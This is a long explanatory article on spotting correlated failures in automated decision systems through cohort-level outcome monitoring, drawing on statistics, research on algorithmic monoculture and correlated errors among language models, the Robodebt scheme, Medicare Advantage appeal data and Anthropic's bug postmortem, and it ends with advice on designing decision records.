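# Detecting correlated failures in automated decisions through cohort-level outcome monitoring

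## How one fault produces thousands of wrong decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about individual cases, using either fixed rules or a model trained on past data. Public agencies use such systems to assess claims, and insurers and lenders use them too. *Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes their tasks in public benefits, which range from clerical data entry to deciding who is eligible and how much care a person receives. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, a British minister told Parliament that automated processes at the Department for Work and Pensions had handled 44.46 million claims, though handling a claim may involve much less than deciding it.

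One fault in an automated decision system can make many decisions wrong in the same way. A correlated failure is a set of wrong decisions that share a cause and so occur together rather than independently. Each affected person sees a single refusal, so the pattern is visible only to someone who looks at many cases. In cohort-level outcome monitoring, an organisation or regulator sorts cases into cohorts that share a recorded feature, such as age band, software version, data source or week of decision. It then compares the outcomes in each cohort with what it would expect if nothing had gone wrong. An outcome is what the system decided and, where known, what happened afterwards.

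### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Human officials make mistakes for many separate reasons. One misreads a payslip and another misses a letter at the bottom of a file, but their colleagues will probably not make the same mistakes that day. If software misreads a payslip with a certain layout, though, it misreads every payslip with that layout until somebody changes the program.

If 10,000 cases each have a 2% chance of a wrong decision and the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong decisions is 200, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. Almost every batch of 10,000 will contain between 160 and 240 wrong decisions. If the errors instead come from a single fault that has a 2% chance of occurring in each batch and makes every decision in it wrong, the expected number is still 200. But on average, 98 batches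 in 100 will contain no wrong decisions and the other two will contain 10,000 each, so the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 1,400. Both systems have a long-run error rate of 2%, so an agency that tracks only that rate cannot tell which one it is running.

Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, for which statisticians write ρ (rho), measures where. Take two cases from the same group, and let p be the error rate:

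ρ = (probability that both are wrong − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

ρ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when all the decisions in a group are right or wrong together. With an error rate of 2% and a ρ of 0.05, finding one wrong decision raises the chance that another decision in its group is wrong from 2% to 6.9%.

Survey researchers learn less about a country from ten interviews in one village than from ten interviews in ten villages. They correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group. This is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the 10,000 cases fall into 100 groups of 100, with a ρ of 0.05 inside each group, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The variance grows from 196 to about 1,166, and the standard deviation from 14 to 34. The 10,000 cases then provide about as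 much information about the error rate as 1,681 independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. If all 10,000 cases form one group, a ρ of only 0.01 gives a design effect of about 101 and a standard deviation of 141.

The contrast with human officials is a matter of degree, since a misprinted manual can mislead a whole office. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that people also make correlated errors because they share a culture and draw on overlapping information. It gives the example of hiring managers, who tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. But human bias varies a good deal between workplaces. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of US employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.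 An applicant who met a biased firm therefore had a fair chance of meeting a less biased one next.

### Where the faults enter

Court records give the best systematic view of what goes wrong in public benefits. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas (2025) analysed 71 federal and state court dockets from lawsuits contesting algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and nutrition assistance. Gules-Guctas found that outcomes departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the systems' inherent limits spoiled the translation of a statute into program logic. An earlier dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), explains these limits. A statistical tool sorts people into categories and cannot take account of individual circumstances, and in fraud cases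 a statistical association does not establish that a particular claimant did anything wrong.

Lawsuits cover only the faults that somebody noticed, could explain and had the means to litigate, so they show that a type of fault occurs but are weak evidence of how often it does. For monitoring, it also helps to sort faults by where they enter the system, because that determines which cases go wrong together.

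A programmer may mistranslate a rule into code. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a law article on automation in US government, reports that programmers embedded erroneous rules in public-benefits systems, more often by mistake or inattention than by intent. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment-fraud system are the best-known examples of software applying a wrong rule to large numbers of people. The error affects everyone the rule applies to, starting the day the software goes live, so there may be no earlier period without the error to use for comparison.

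Code that was correct when written can also become wrong later. Suppose a legislature raises an income limit from 1 April and nobody updates the program. From that day, the system wrongly refuses every applicant whose income lies between the old limit and the new one. The software has not changed, so a review of recent releases would not find the cause.

Bad data produces a different pattern. The rule is correct and the program applies it correctly, but the input is wrong. For example, an employer files earnings under the wrong month, or a component that reads scanned forms drops a decimal point. The wrong decisions then cluster by data source or by form, and they can begin on a day when the agency changed nothing.

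When a learned model makes the decisions, an update can shift thousands of them overnight, and so can an edit to the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each case. This can happen even while average quality improves. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models from ten developers choose between two job applicants. They tested each model in its base version and again after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a predictor of text into a usable assistant. In 121,600 trials for each version, they varied the name and graduation date on one of the two profiles to signal race, gender and age. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. In the one model family whose intermediate versions they could examine,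 the age bias came from supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. That step also brought the largest gain in picking applicants by their skills and experience, so a developer who tested only for overall quality would have approved the change.

Finally, a fault can enter through a supplier that serves several organisations. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, and a lawsuit exposed its defects. The published version of *The Automated Administrative State* reports that New York officials were still using the algorithm afterwards. When a fault affects several agencies in this way, no single agency holds the records that would show its full extent.

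### The same person failing everywhere

When organisations share suppliers, every system that decides about a person can fail that same person. Researchers often discuss this under the same heading as a fault in one system that produces wrong decisions about many people, but it is a separate problem. An agency can look for a fault in one of its systems in its own files, whereas finding a person whom every system fails requires following that person through several organisations.

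Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even without a comparable failure. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a common algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. The paper proves that for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two people hired would be better on average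 if both firms used their own evaluators.

The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that picks after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. The loss then comes from the second hire, because a firm that shares its rival's list has to take the runner-up, while a firm with its own list can judge the remaining candidates independently.

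To measure how far failures pile up on the same people, the 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues introduced a ratio. They call the underlying harm outcome homogenization, meaning that particular individuals or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. For k systems,

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

where each f is one system's failure rate. A value of 1 is what independence would give. If three systems each fail 10% of people, chance alone predicts that all three will fail one person in 1,000. If they in fact fail 20 in 1,000, H is 20. Dividing by the failure rates keeps the measure from simply rewarding accuracy, so that a set of very accurate systems can still score badly if its few failures land on the same people.

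Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably raised H on three datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results depending on the adaptation method.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows why models trained on shared data can make the same mistake. Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified applicants, and that five lenders all train their models on the same sample of 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains nobody from the group. All five models may then reject its members, because the data contains no evidence that such people qualify. If each lender used an independent sample of that size, the chance that all five samples lacked the group would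 be below 1%. Applying to five lenders with similar models may therefore give a person no more chance of approval than applying to one.

Deployed systems show the pattern too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined nine commercial models for text, images and speech. In every setting, the models all failed or all succeeded together more often than their separate error rates predicted. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), a summary of that work, when one model improved, the gains went to people whom the other models already classified correctly. Some of the overlap occurs because certain cases are hard for anyone, and human error and disagreement did partly predict where the models failed. But difficulty does not explain all of it, because on images of skin lesions the models' outcomes were more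 uniform than chance for darker skin and slightly less uniform than chance for lighter skin, while two dermatologists who judged the same images showed no such difference.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real job applications. It analyzes about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one supplier, pymetrics, using online games. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got a "do not recommend" for all four, whereas independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would give about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got a "do not recommend" for all ten, which is also more than chance predicts. The supplier reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so different models often scored the same input. For comparison, the paper also analyzes an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented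 applications to 108 large US firms, and finds that rejections there were consistent with independent decisions.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters wrote the invented applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Those differences alone would make some people fail repeatedly, even if every employer judged independently. A rejection is also not necessarily an error. The data show that outcomes cluster on the same people, but not how many of those people were wrongly rejected.

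### Correlated errors among language models

Buying language models from different suppliers protects against shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which any two good models will show. On one public leaderboard, the models agreed in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, they agreed in 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, which suggests that the problem will not fade as models improve.

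Later studies also found that different language models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine language models evaluating answers. This gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent ones. An agency that has a second language model check the first one's decisions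 should therefore give their agreement less weight than agreement between independent reviewers.

In simulated hiring, these correlations leave more applicants rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but when each firm ranked applicants with a randomly drawn language model, about 20% got none. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, the share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. After post-training, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Part of the rise occurred because the models got better at recognising the stronger applicant and so agreed more often. The spread between groups is harder to justify, and Bone and colleagues trace it mainly to age.

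### Does monoculture exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the danger. Their main argument is that sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people go without a job. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people miss out either way. Even under a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because the first firm's runner-up moves to the top of the list once its first choice has gone. Separate algorithms don't guarantee anyone a job either, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second can be left out if each firm has a different favourite. With three candidates and two firms, and every ranking equally likely, a given candidate has a one in three chance of going jobless in both cases (2 of the 6 possible rankings under a shared algorithm, and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings under separate ones).

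As Hedden and Raghavan make clear, the argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. If each firm hires everyone who scores above a set threshold, a person has better odds of getting a job with several different algorithms than with one. They set this case aside for hiring because it assumes that using different algorithms creates extra jobs. It is more realistic for benefits, because an agency normally pays everyone who qualifies, and wrongly refusing one person does not give the money to another applicant. The argument is therefore strongest where places are scarce, and much weaker where everyone eligible is legally entitled to something. A benefits claimant also tends to have only one agency to apply to, so a fault in that agency's system is enough to exclude them completely.

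Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination and other faults may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm produces all the outcomes, because investigators can trace the results to one source. When many algorithms interact to produce the outcomes, the cause is hard to isolate. Having a single source helps monitoring only if someone collects the outcomes and acts on them. New York, for example, continued to use the Arkansas tool with a defect that had already been exposed in court.

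### A fault in one cohort

Outcome monitoring works best on a column, where a single cause leads one system to make wrong decisions about many people. Suppose a benefits agency's system decides 2,000 cases a day and denies 12% of them. The denial rate is the share of decided cases, in a given cohort and period, that the system refused, cut off or penalised. The baseline is the denial rate expected when nothing has gone wrong. In this example it is also 12% and, for simplicity, the same in every cohort.

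One cohort consists of 100 cases a day whose income figures come from the same data source. A fault appears in the component that reads those figures, and the system starts denying 20 of the 100 cases every day regardless of their merits. At the baseline denial rate of 12%, an average of 2.4 of those 20 would have been denied anyway. The other 17.6 would have been approved, so the fault adds an average of 17.6 wrong decisions a day. The system's other 1,980 daily cases are unaffected.

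An agency that monitors its denial rates may detect a fault late, or it may raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when the system has no fault. The detection delay is the time, or the number of wrong decisions, between the start of a fault and the first alarm. False alarms are hard to avoid because denial rates also move for other reasons, such as a change in case mix, the composition of the incoming cases. For example, a factory closure can bring in many applicants who have too much redundancy pay to qualify. The people affected by the 17.6 daily errors know none of these figures, and each has a letter about only their own refused claim.

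## Why complaints reveal a shared fault late

Organisations usually learn about wrong decisions from the people who receive them. A complaint is any challenge by an affected person, and an appeal is a complaint that formally asks for the decision to be remade. Each complaint concerns one case, so a shared fault stays hidden until somebody notices that several complaints have the same cause. By then the fault may have been producing wrong decisions for months.

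### From a wrong decision to a recognised pattern

Five things have to happen before a wrong decision helps anyone see a pattern. The affected person must notice the decision, believe that it is wrong, and complain before the deadline. The organisation must then answer, and somebody must connect that answer with others like it. Each step adds delay and loses some cases. If 80% of the remaining cases get through each step, only 33% (0.8⁵) of the original cases get through all five.

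Some people never respond to the letter telling them of a decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from current and former welfare recipients, some of whom could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on the files of vulnerable people should have exempted them or brought them extra help, but the markers often lapsed.

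People who do read the letter will complain only if they suspect that the organisation, and not they, made a mistake. Someone refused because of a misread payslip gets the same letter as someone who really earns too much, unless the letter shows the figures the system used. Checking is harder when the records are old. Robodebt recipients had to establish what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them at the time to expect this. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme called that unreasonable, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection published by an advocacy group.

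A formal challenge takes time and often money. Louise Macleod, a former official at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, told the commission that people on welfare lacked the means to go to a tribunal or the Federal Court. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) also reports her concern that the department appeared to be bypassing the proper process for internal reviews, which would have left complainants with no option to appeal.

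A complaint can take months to resolve even when the error is plain. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a woman in Brighton, Michigan, who was eligible for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2025 she was denied coverage because of an error in the state's benefits system, and the state reversed the denial only after months of pushback. She was a former bank manager and comfortable with technology, yet she wanted to give up several times. People with less experience of paperwork, or in worse health, are presumably more likely to stop.

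The last step, searching for other files with the same error, is the easiest to miss because it is often nobody's job. A caseworker who corrects one file has dealt with the complaint and has no particular reason to look further. Prompt corrections can hide a shared fault for longer, since they satisfy the people who had the most reason to demand a wider inquiry.

### How many denials lead to an appeal

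In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data, counts 52.8 million requests in 2024, of which insurers denied 4.1 million in whole or in part. People appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals overturned the denial at least partly.

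About 3.6 million denials therefore went unchallenged, and insurers reversed about 380,000 on appeal, or 9% of all denials. These figures cover decisions by staff as well as software. They don't show that four-fifths of the unchallenged denials were wrong, because people with strong cases may appeal more often, and KFF notes that some requests may have initially lacked necessary documents.

Appeal counts are a poor guide to where errors are, because people appeal some kinds of denial much more often than others. Among the large insurers, the appeal rate ran from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. KFF also reports that in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport in 2022 but only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment. Yet 63.9% of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared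 with 26.3% of the ambulance appeals. An official who investigated services in order of appeal rate would have started with ambulances and probably left the equipment until last.

Appeal rates also change over time. In Medicare Advantage, the rate was 7.5% in 2019. An insurer that matched the average and issued the same number of denials in 2019 and 2024 would have received about 50% more appeals in 2024, even without a fault.

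The federal government collects appeal figures for each insurer's contract, which usually covers several plans, and does not break them down by type of service. If a fault wrongly refused one kind of scan, the extra appeals would appear only as part of the contract's total. The government is testing a more detailed collection this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### How long a fault takes to show up in appeals

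Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example has an appeal rate of 11.5%. Its normal 240 denials a day lead to 27.6 appeals. The fault adds 17.6 wrong denials a day, which lead to about 2 more appeals (17.6 × 0.115 = 2.02).

The number of appeals varies from day to day anyway. If people appeal independently of one another, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of its average, here √27.6, or 5.25. The extra appeals come to only 0.39 standard deviations, too few to notice in the daily totals.

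Adding up several days helps. The excess grows in proportion to the number of days, whereas the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number. Let b be the normal number of appeals a day and e the number that the fault adds. The expected excess reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a deviation seriously, after

days = 9b / e²

With b = 27.6 and e = 2.02, this gives 61 days. By then the system has wrongly refused about 1,070 people.

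Now suppose the agency counts only the appeals from the affected cohort of 100 cases a day. These cases normally produce 12 denials and 1.38 appeals a day. The fault still adds 2.02 appeals a day, which more than doubles the count. The formula gives a wait of about 3 days, with about 53 wrong refusals in that time. The wait is 20 times shorter because the cohort is a twentieth of the system.

A lower appeal rate lengthens both waits by the same factor. For the same agency, the table uses the lowest and highest rates that KFF found among the large insurers.

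| Appeal rate | Days needed, counting all appeals | Days needed, counting the affected cohort's appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 436 | 22 |
| 11.5% | 61 | 3 |
| 19.9% | 35 | 2 |

These numbers are rough. Very small counts exceed three standard deviations by chance more often than large ones do, so a careful agency would wait somewhat longer than 3 days. Real appeals also bunch together after holidays or news reports, which makes the total noisier, so 61 days is too short. And an agency that doesn't know which cohort is affected has to check many of them, which creates more false alarms. Formal tests on complaint data can allow for some of these problems.

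The calculation also assumes that wrongly refused people appeal as often as everyone else. The wait for the whole system falls from 61 days to 15 if they appeal twice as often, because they know their own circumstances, and rises to about eight months if they appeal half as often. The wait depends on the square of e, so a fault takes far longer to show when it affects people who seldom complain.

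These figures leave out the time people take to file. If every appeal arrives 30 days after the denial, the 61 days become 91 and the 3 days become 33, with about 1,600 and 580 wrong refusals respectively. Some filing delay is inherent in complaints, and in this example it adds 30 days. Agencies' failure to group appeals adds another 58 days, and that delay is avoidable.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients had declared with the totals employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. If the average was more than a recipient could earn on full benefit, the system assumed an overpayment and raised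 a debt. According to Self Employed Australia's excerpts, a 10% penalty could follow automatically.

Averaging annual income across fortnights is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then spends the other half on benefit with no earnings. The employer reports $13,000 for the whole year, which averages $500 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300, the system calculates an overpayment of $100 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and demands $1,300, even though the student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students were particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

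Before Robodebt, the department seldom averaged incomes, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt applied the method by default to anyone who did not supply other information. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the royal commission's findings. The budget was based on a much lower figure. Not responding could therefore lead to an averaged debt, so the scheme's errors fell heavily on people who were unlikely to complain.

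Some recipients took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases, starting in 2016, the department's use of averaging meant the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate. In another 114 it accepted the method. (A minister's answer in Parliament, published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives 424 rejections.) By the newspaper's count, the tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of these cases. But the government later reimbursed 381,000 people, about 880 for every rejection.

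In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. An appeal would have made the cases public, but the department did not appeal. It accepted such rulings where convenient for the people who had won, and continued averaging for everyone else.

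Elizabeth Bundy, the head of the department's appeals branch, told the commission that she had never read the March 2017 ruling. She testified that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people could not read every one, The New Daily reported in *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. That is 33 decisions per person per year, though the branch had other work. The branch could have found the pattern without reading all 13,000 if it had known whether the department used averaging in each case and whether the tribunal accepted the debt.

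According to the Attorney-General's Department, neither of the two departments responsible for the scheme had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions together. The Administrative Review Council, which used to monitor how agencies applied administrative law and advise the attorney-general, might have done this for them. But Crikey reports that the government stopped funding the council in the 2015–16 budget, which also created Robodebt.

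Complaints to the Ombudsman had more effect at first. Those about social security almost doubled between October and December 2016, a few months after the department put the scheme online, and the rise prompted an investigation. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 identified several flaws but did not say that averaging was unlawful, and the government cited it in the scheme's defence. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the investigators and withheld 2014 legal advice that cast doubt on the method.

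Litigation finally ended the practice. Two recipients sued in the Federal Court in 2019, and within days of the first filing the department recalculated the debt of the woman who filed it. The commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a judgment on averaging itself. After an adverse opinion from the Solicitor-General in September, the government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. It reimbursed $746 million and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

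### A failure to detect, or a failure to act?

The department had strong evidence of the fault before it sent the first letters. In 2014 its own staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the method might not be consistent with the law. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her managers that staff could not gather the information they needed to check a debt properly. An alarm on outcomes would have given the department's leaders little information beyond what their own staff had already found.

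The timing also suggests that detection was the smaller problem. The royal commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. By then the department had been averaging on a large scale for 18 months, and it continued for almost three more years. A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the original online system, which ran until early 2017, and 928,751 under its two successors. About 81% of the reviews therefore came after the warning signs were public. The share of wrong debts may differ, because these are counts of reviews and the department suspended averaging in some cases for part of 2017.

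But most of this evidence, including the 2014 comparison, the legal advice and the tribunal's rulings, stayed inside the government. Even within the department, it did not always reach the top. Renée Leon, who became secretary in September 2017, later testified that she repeatedly asked the department's chief lawyer whether the scheme was lawful and was assured that it was. That lawyer had received summaries of tribunal cases about the scheme from the appeals branch in April 2017, and in May an updated version that included Carney's ruling. So somebody had begun to group the cases, but this led to no wider review.

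The figures that became public did not show whether the debts were correct. In early 2017 the department said that about 80% of its initial letters had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But the debts themselves could be wrong, and the 80% figure counted wrong debts as successes. A published sample of debts recalculated from payslips would have shown how often they were wrong, and the department had already done a similar exercise in 2014.

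Robodebt continued mainly because the department's leaders were unwilling to stop it. The people who might have forced them to stop depended on the department for evidence, and failed largely because they did not detect the fault. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would help with detection, including a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, publication of first-level decisions with wider implications, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The commission also doubted that individual appeals could have stopped the scheme, writing that "individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

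### When users notice before the provider does

Complaints are sometimes the first sign of a fault even when the organisation measures quality carefully. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that made its language model Claude give worse answers. The first, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. By then it had introduced two more bugs, on 25 and 26 August.

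Anthropic tested its models regularly, but the tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. At first, the company could not distinguish the user reports from the usual variation in feedback. Because only 0.8% of requests were affected, some early reports may have had nothing to do with the bug. Users deserve credit for noticing a problem before the company's tests did, but it is less clear that their first reports were a usable warning.

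The complaints were again hard to group, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the mixture looked like random deterioration. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour. Negative reports jumped the same day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. Comparing the reports by server type might have exposed the link sooner, though the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could examine.

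These users had advantages that few benefits claimants have. They could compare today's answers with yesterday's and complain by pressing a button, and some saw obvious errors, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English reply. Even so, their reports did not lead to an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic has since committed to running its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public, and it still asks users for reports because they helped it isolate the bugs.

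### What complaints can reveal that counts cannot

A metric covers only the harms that people thought to measure, and it can even count a harm as a success. Robodebt's managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews it completed and the money it saved, so every wrong debt improved their figures. Complainants and front-line staff described what those figures left out. In January 2017 a whistle-blower reported that the system counted income twice when it misidentified employers, that it charged recovery fees where none should apply, and that the department did not let staff check its results against evidence people had already sent in. An alarm on the number of debts would not have distinguished these problems from one another.

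Complaints can also expose a fault that was present from the first day, as income averaging was in Robodebt. Recipients with payslips could tell from them that a debt was wrong, without comparing it to an earlier, fault-free period.

The 61-day calculation uses only the number of appeals, but an appeal also contains reasons, and sometimes one appeal is enough to reveal a shared fault. If the student in the example proves that the $1,300 debt is false, the proof also identifies a flaw in the rule that affects anyone whose earnings rose and fell during the year. Carney explained this in his first ruling, in March 2017. He did not say how many people had such debts, but the department could have found out by searching its records for every debt calculated by averaging.

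## Recording outcomes and choosing the cohorts to compare

An organisation can compare cohorts only by features it recorded at the time. The Australian department, for example, could have searched for averaged debts only if each file showed how the department had calculated the debt. Similarly, an organisation that doesn't store the software version with each decision can't later check whether version 14 refuses more people than version 13 did.

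### The decision record

An organisation should keep a record of every decision, approvals included, because a denial rate needs both.

| What to record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Date and time of the application and of the decision | Whether a problem began before or after a change |
| Outcome, including partial refusals and reductions | A fault that cuts awards without refusing them |
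| Main reason for a refusal, as a code | A sudden rise in one reason, such as missing documents |
| Version of the rules, the model and any prompt | A faulty release |
| Data sources, and the values the system read | A bad data feed or a misread form |
| Supplier or contractor | A fault outside the organisation |
| Any human step, and whether it changed the result | Whether staff catch the system's errors |
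| Age, disability and other relevant characteristics | Who bears the errors |
| Complaints, appeals, reversals and repayments | Which refusals did not survive a second look |

The record needs to include the values used in the decision as well as the name of their source. If an employer corrects a payroll file in June and the record only points to that file, a reviewer looking at a refusal from May will see the corrected figures and be unable to explain the refusal.

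Later events should be recorded as new entries, without overwriting the old ones. If a successful appeal changes "refused" to "approved" in the same field, the original refusal disappears and the refusal rate for the week of that decision falls. A cohort affected by faulty decisions would then look better each time one of its members won an appeal.

The more detailed collection that the US government is testing for Medicare Advantage is a record of this kind. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to collect data on each request for prior authorisation. *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025) sets out the draft fields, which include the service, the diagnosis, the dates of receipt and decision, and the result (fully favourable, partly favourable, adverse or a dismissal). For a refusal, the insurer picks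 one main reason from a list of nine. Each appeal carries the case number of the original request, so CMS can follow a case from refusal to reversal.

The draft leaves out details that would help trace refusals to an automated fault. An insurer must report whether an outside vendor took part in the decision, but not which vendor. No field records what software was used, its version or whether it recommended the refusal. CMS could therefore see a jump in one insurer's refusals of a particular scan, but could not connect it with a software release.

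The data will also arrive late, because insurers will report quarterly and the figures for January to March will be due on 25 May. If a fault began on 1 January, CMS would receive the first data on it 144 days later. At the example agency's rate of 17.6 wrong refusals a day, about 2,500 people would have been wrongly refused by then. A regulator can use such data to investigate, but early warning has to come from the organisation's own daily records.

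### What to divide by

Before an agency can calculate a denial rate, it must choose what to count, including whether a withdrawn application counts as decided and whether to count people or requests. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, says that nursing facilities send an average of two to four further requests per stay to continue a patient's care. An insurer that counts those requests may report a different denial rate from one that leaves them out, even if the two treat patients identically.

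The choice of denominator can change a figure tenfold. CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* is a template for figures that many US insurers must now publish. Its sample data contain 50,000 requests, 10,000 denials, 5,000 appeals and 3,000 approvals after appeal. Those approvals are 60% of appeals, 30% of denials and 6% of requests. The template specifies appeals as the denominator, but the regulation behind it does not specify one. The health research group KFF had to leave one insurer's appeal results out of its comparison of insurers' first figures because that insurer had not reported them as a share of appeals (*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026).

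A denominator can also change without anyone redefining it. Some insurers run "gold card" programmes, which exempt doctors from requesting approval if their requests are nearly always approved. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests and denies 1,000, or 10%. It then exempts doctors who had sent 4,000 of the requests and received 80 of the denials. The next year, the remaining doctors again send 6,000 requests and the insurer denies 920, or 15.3%. The denial rate has risen by about half, although the insurer denied 80 fewer requests.

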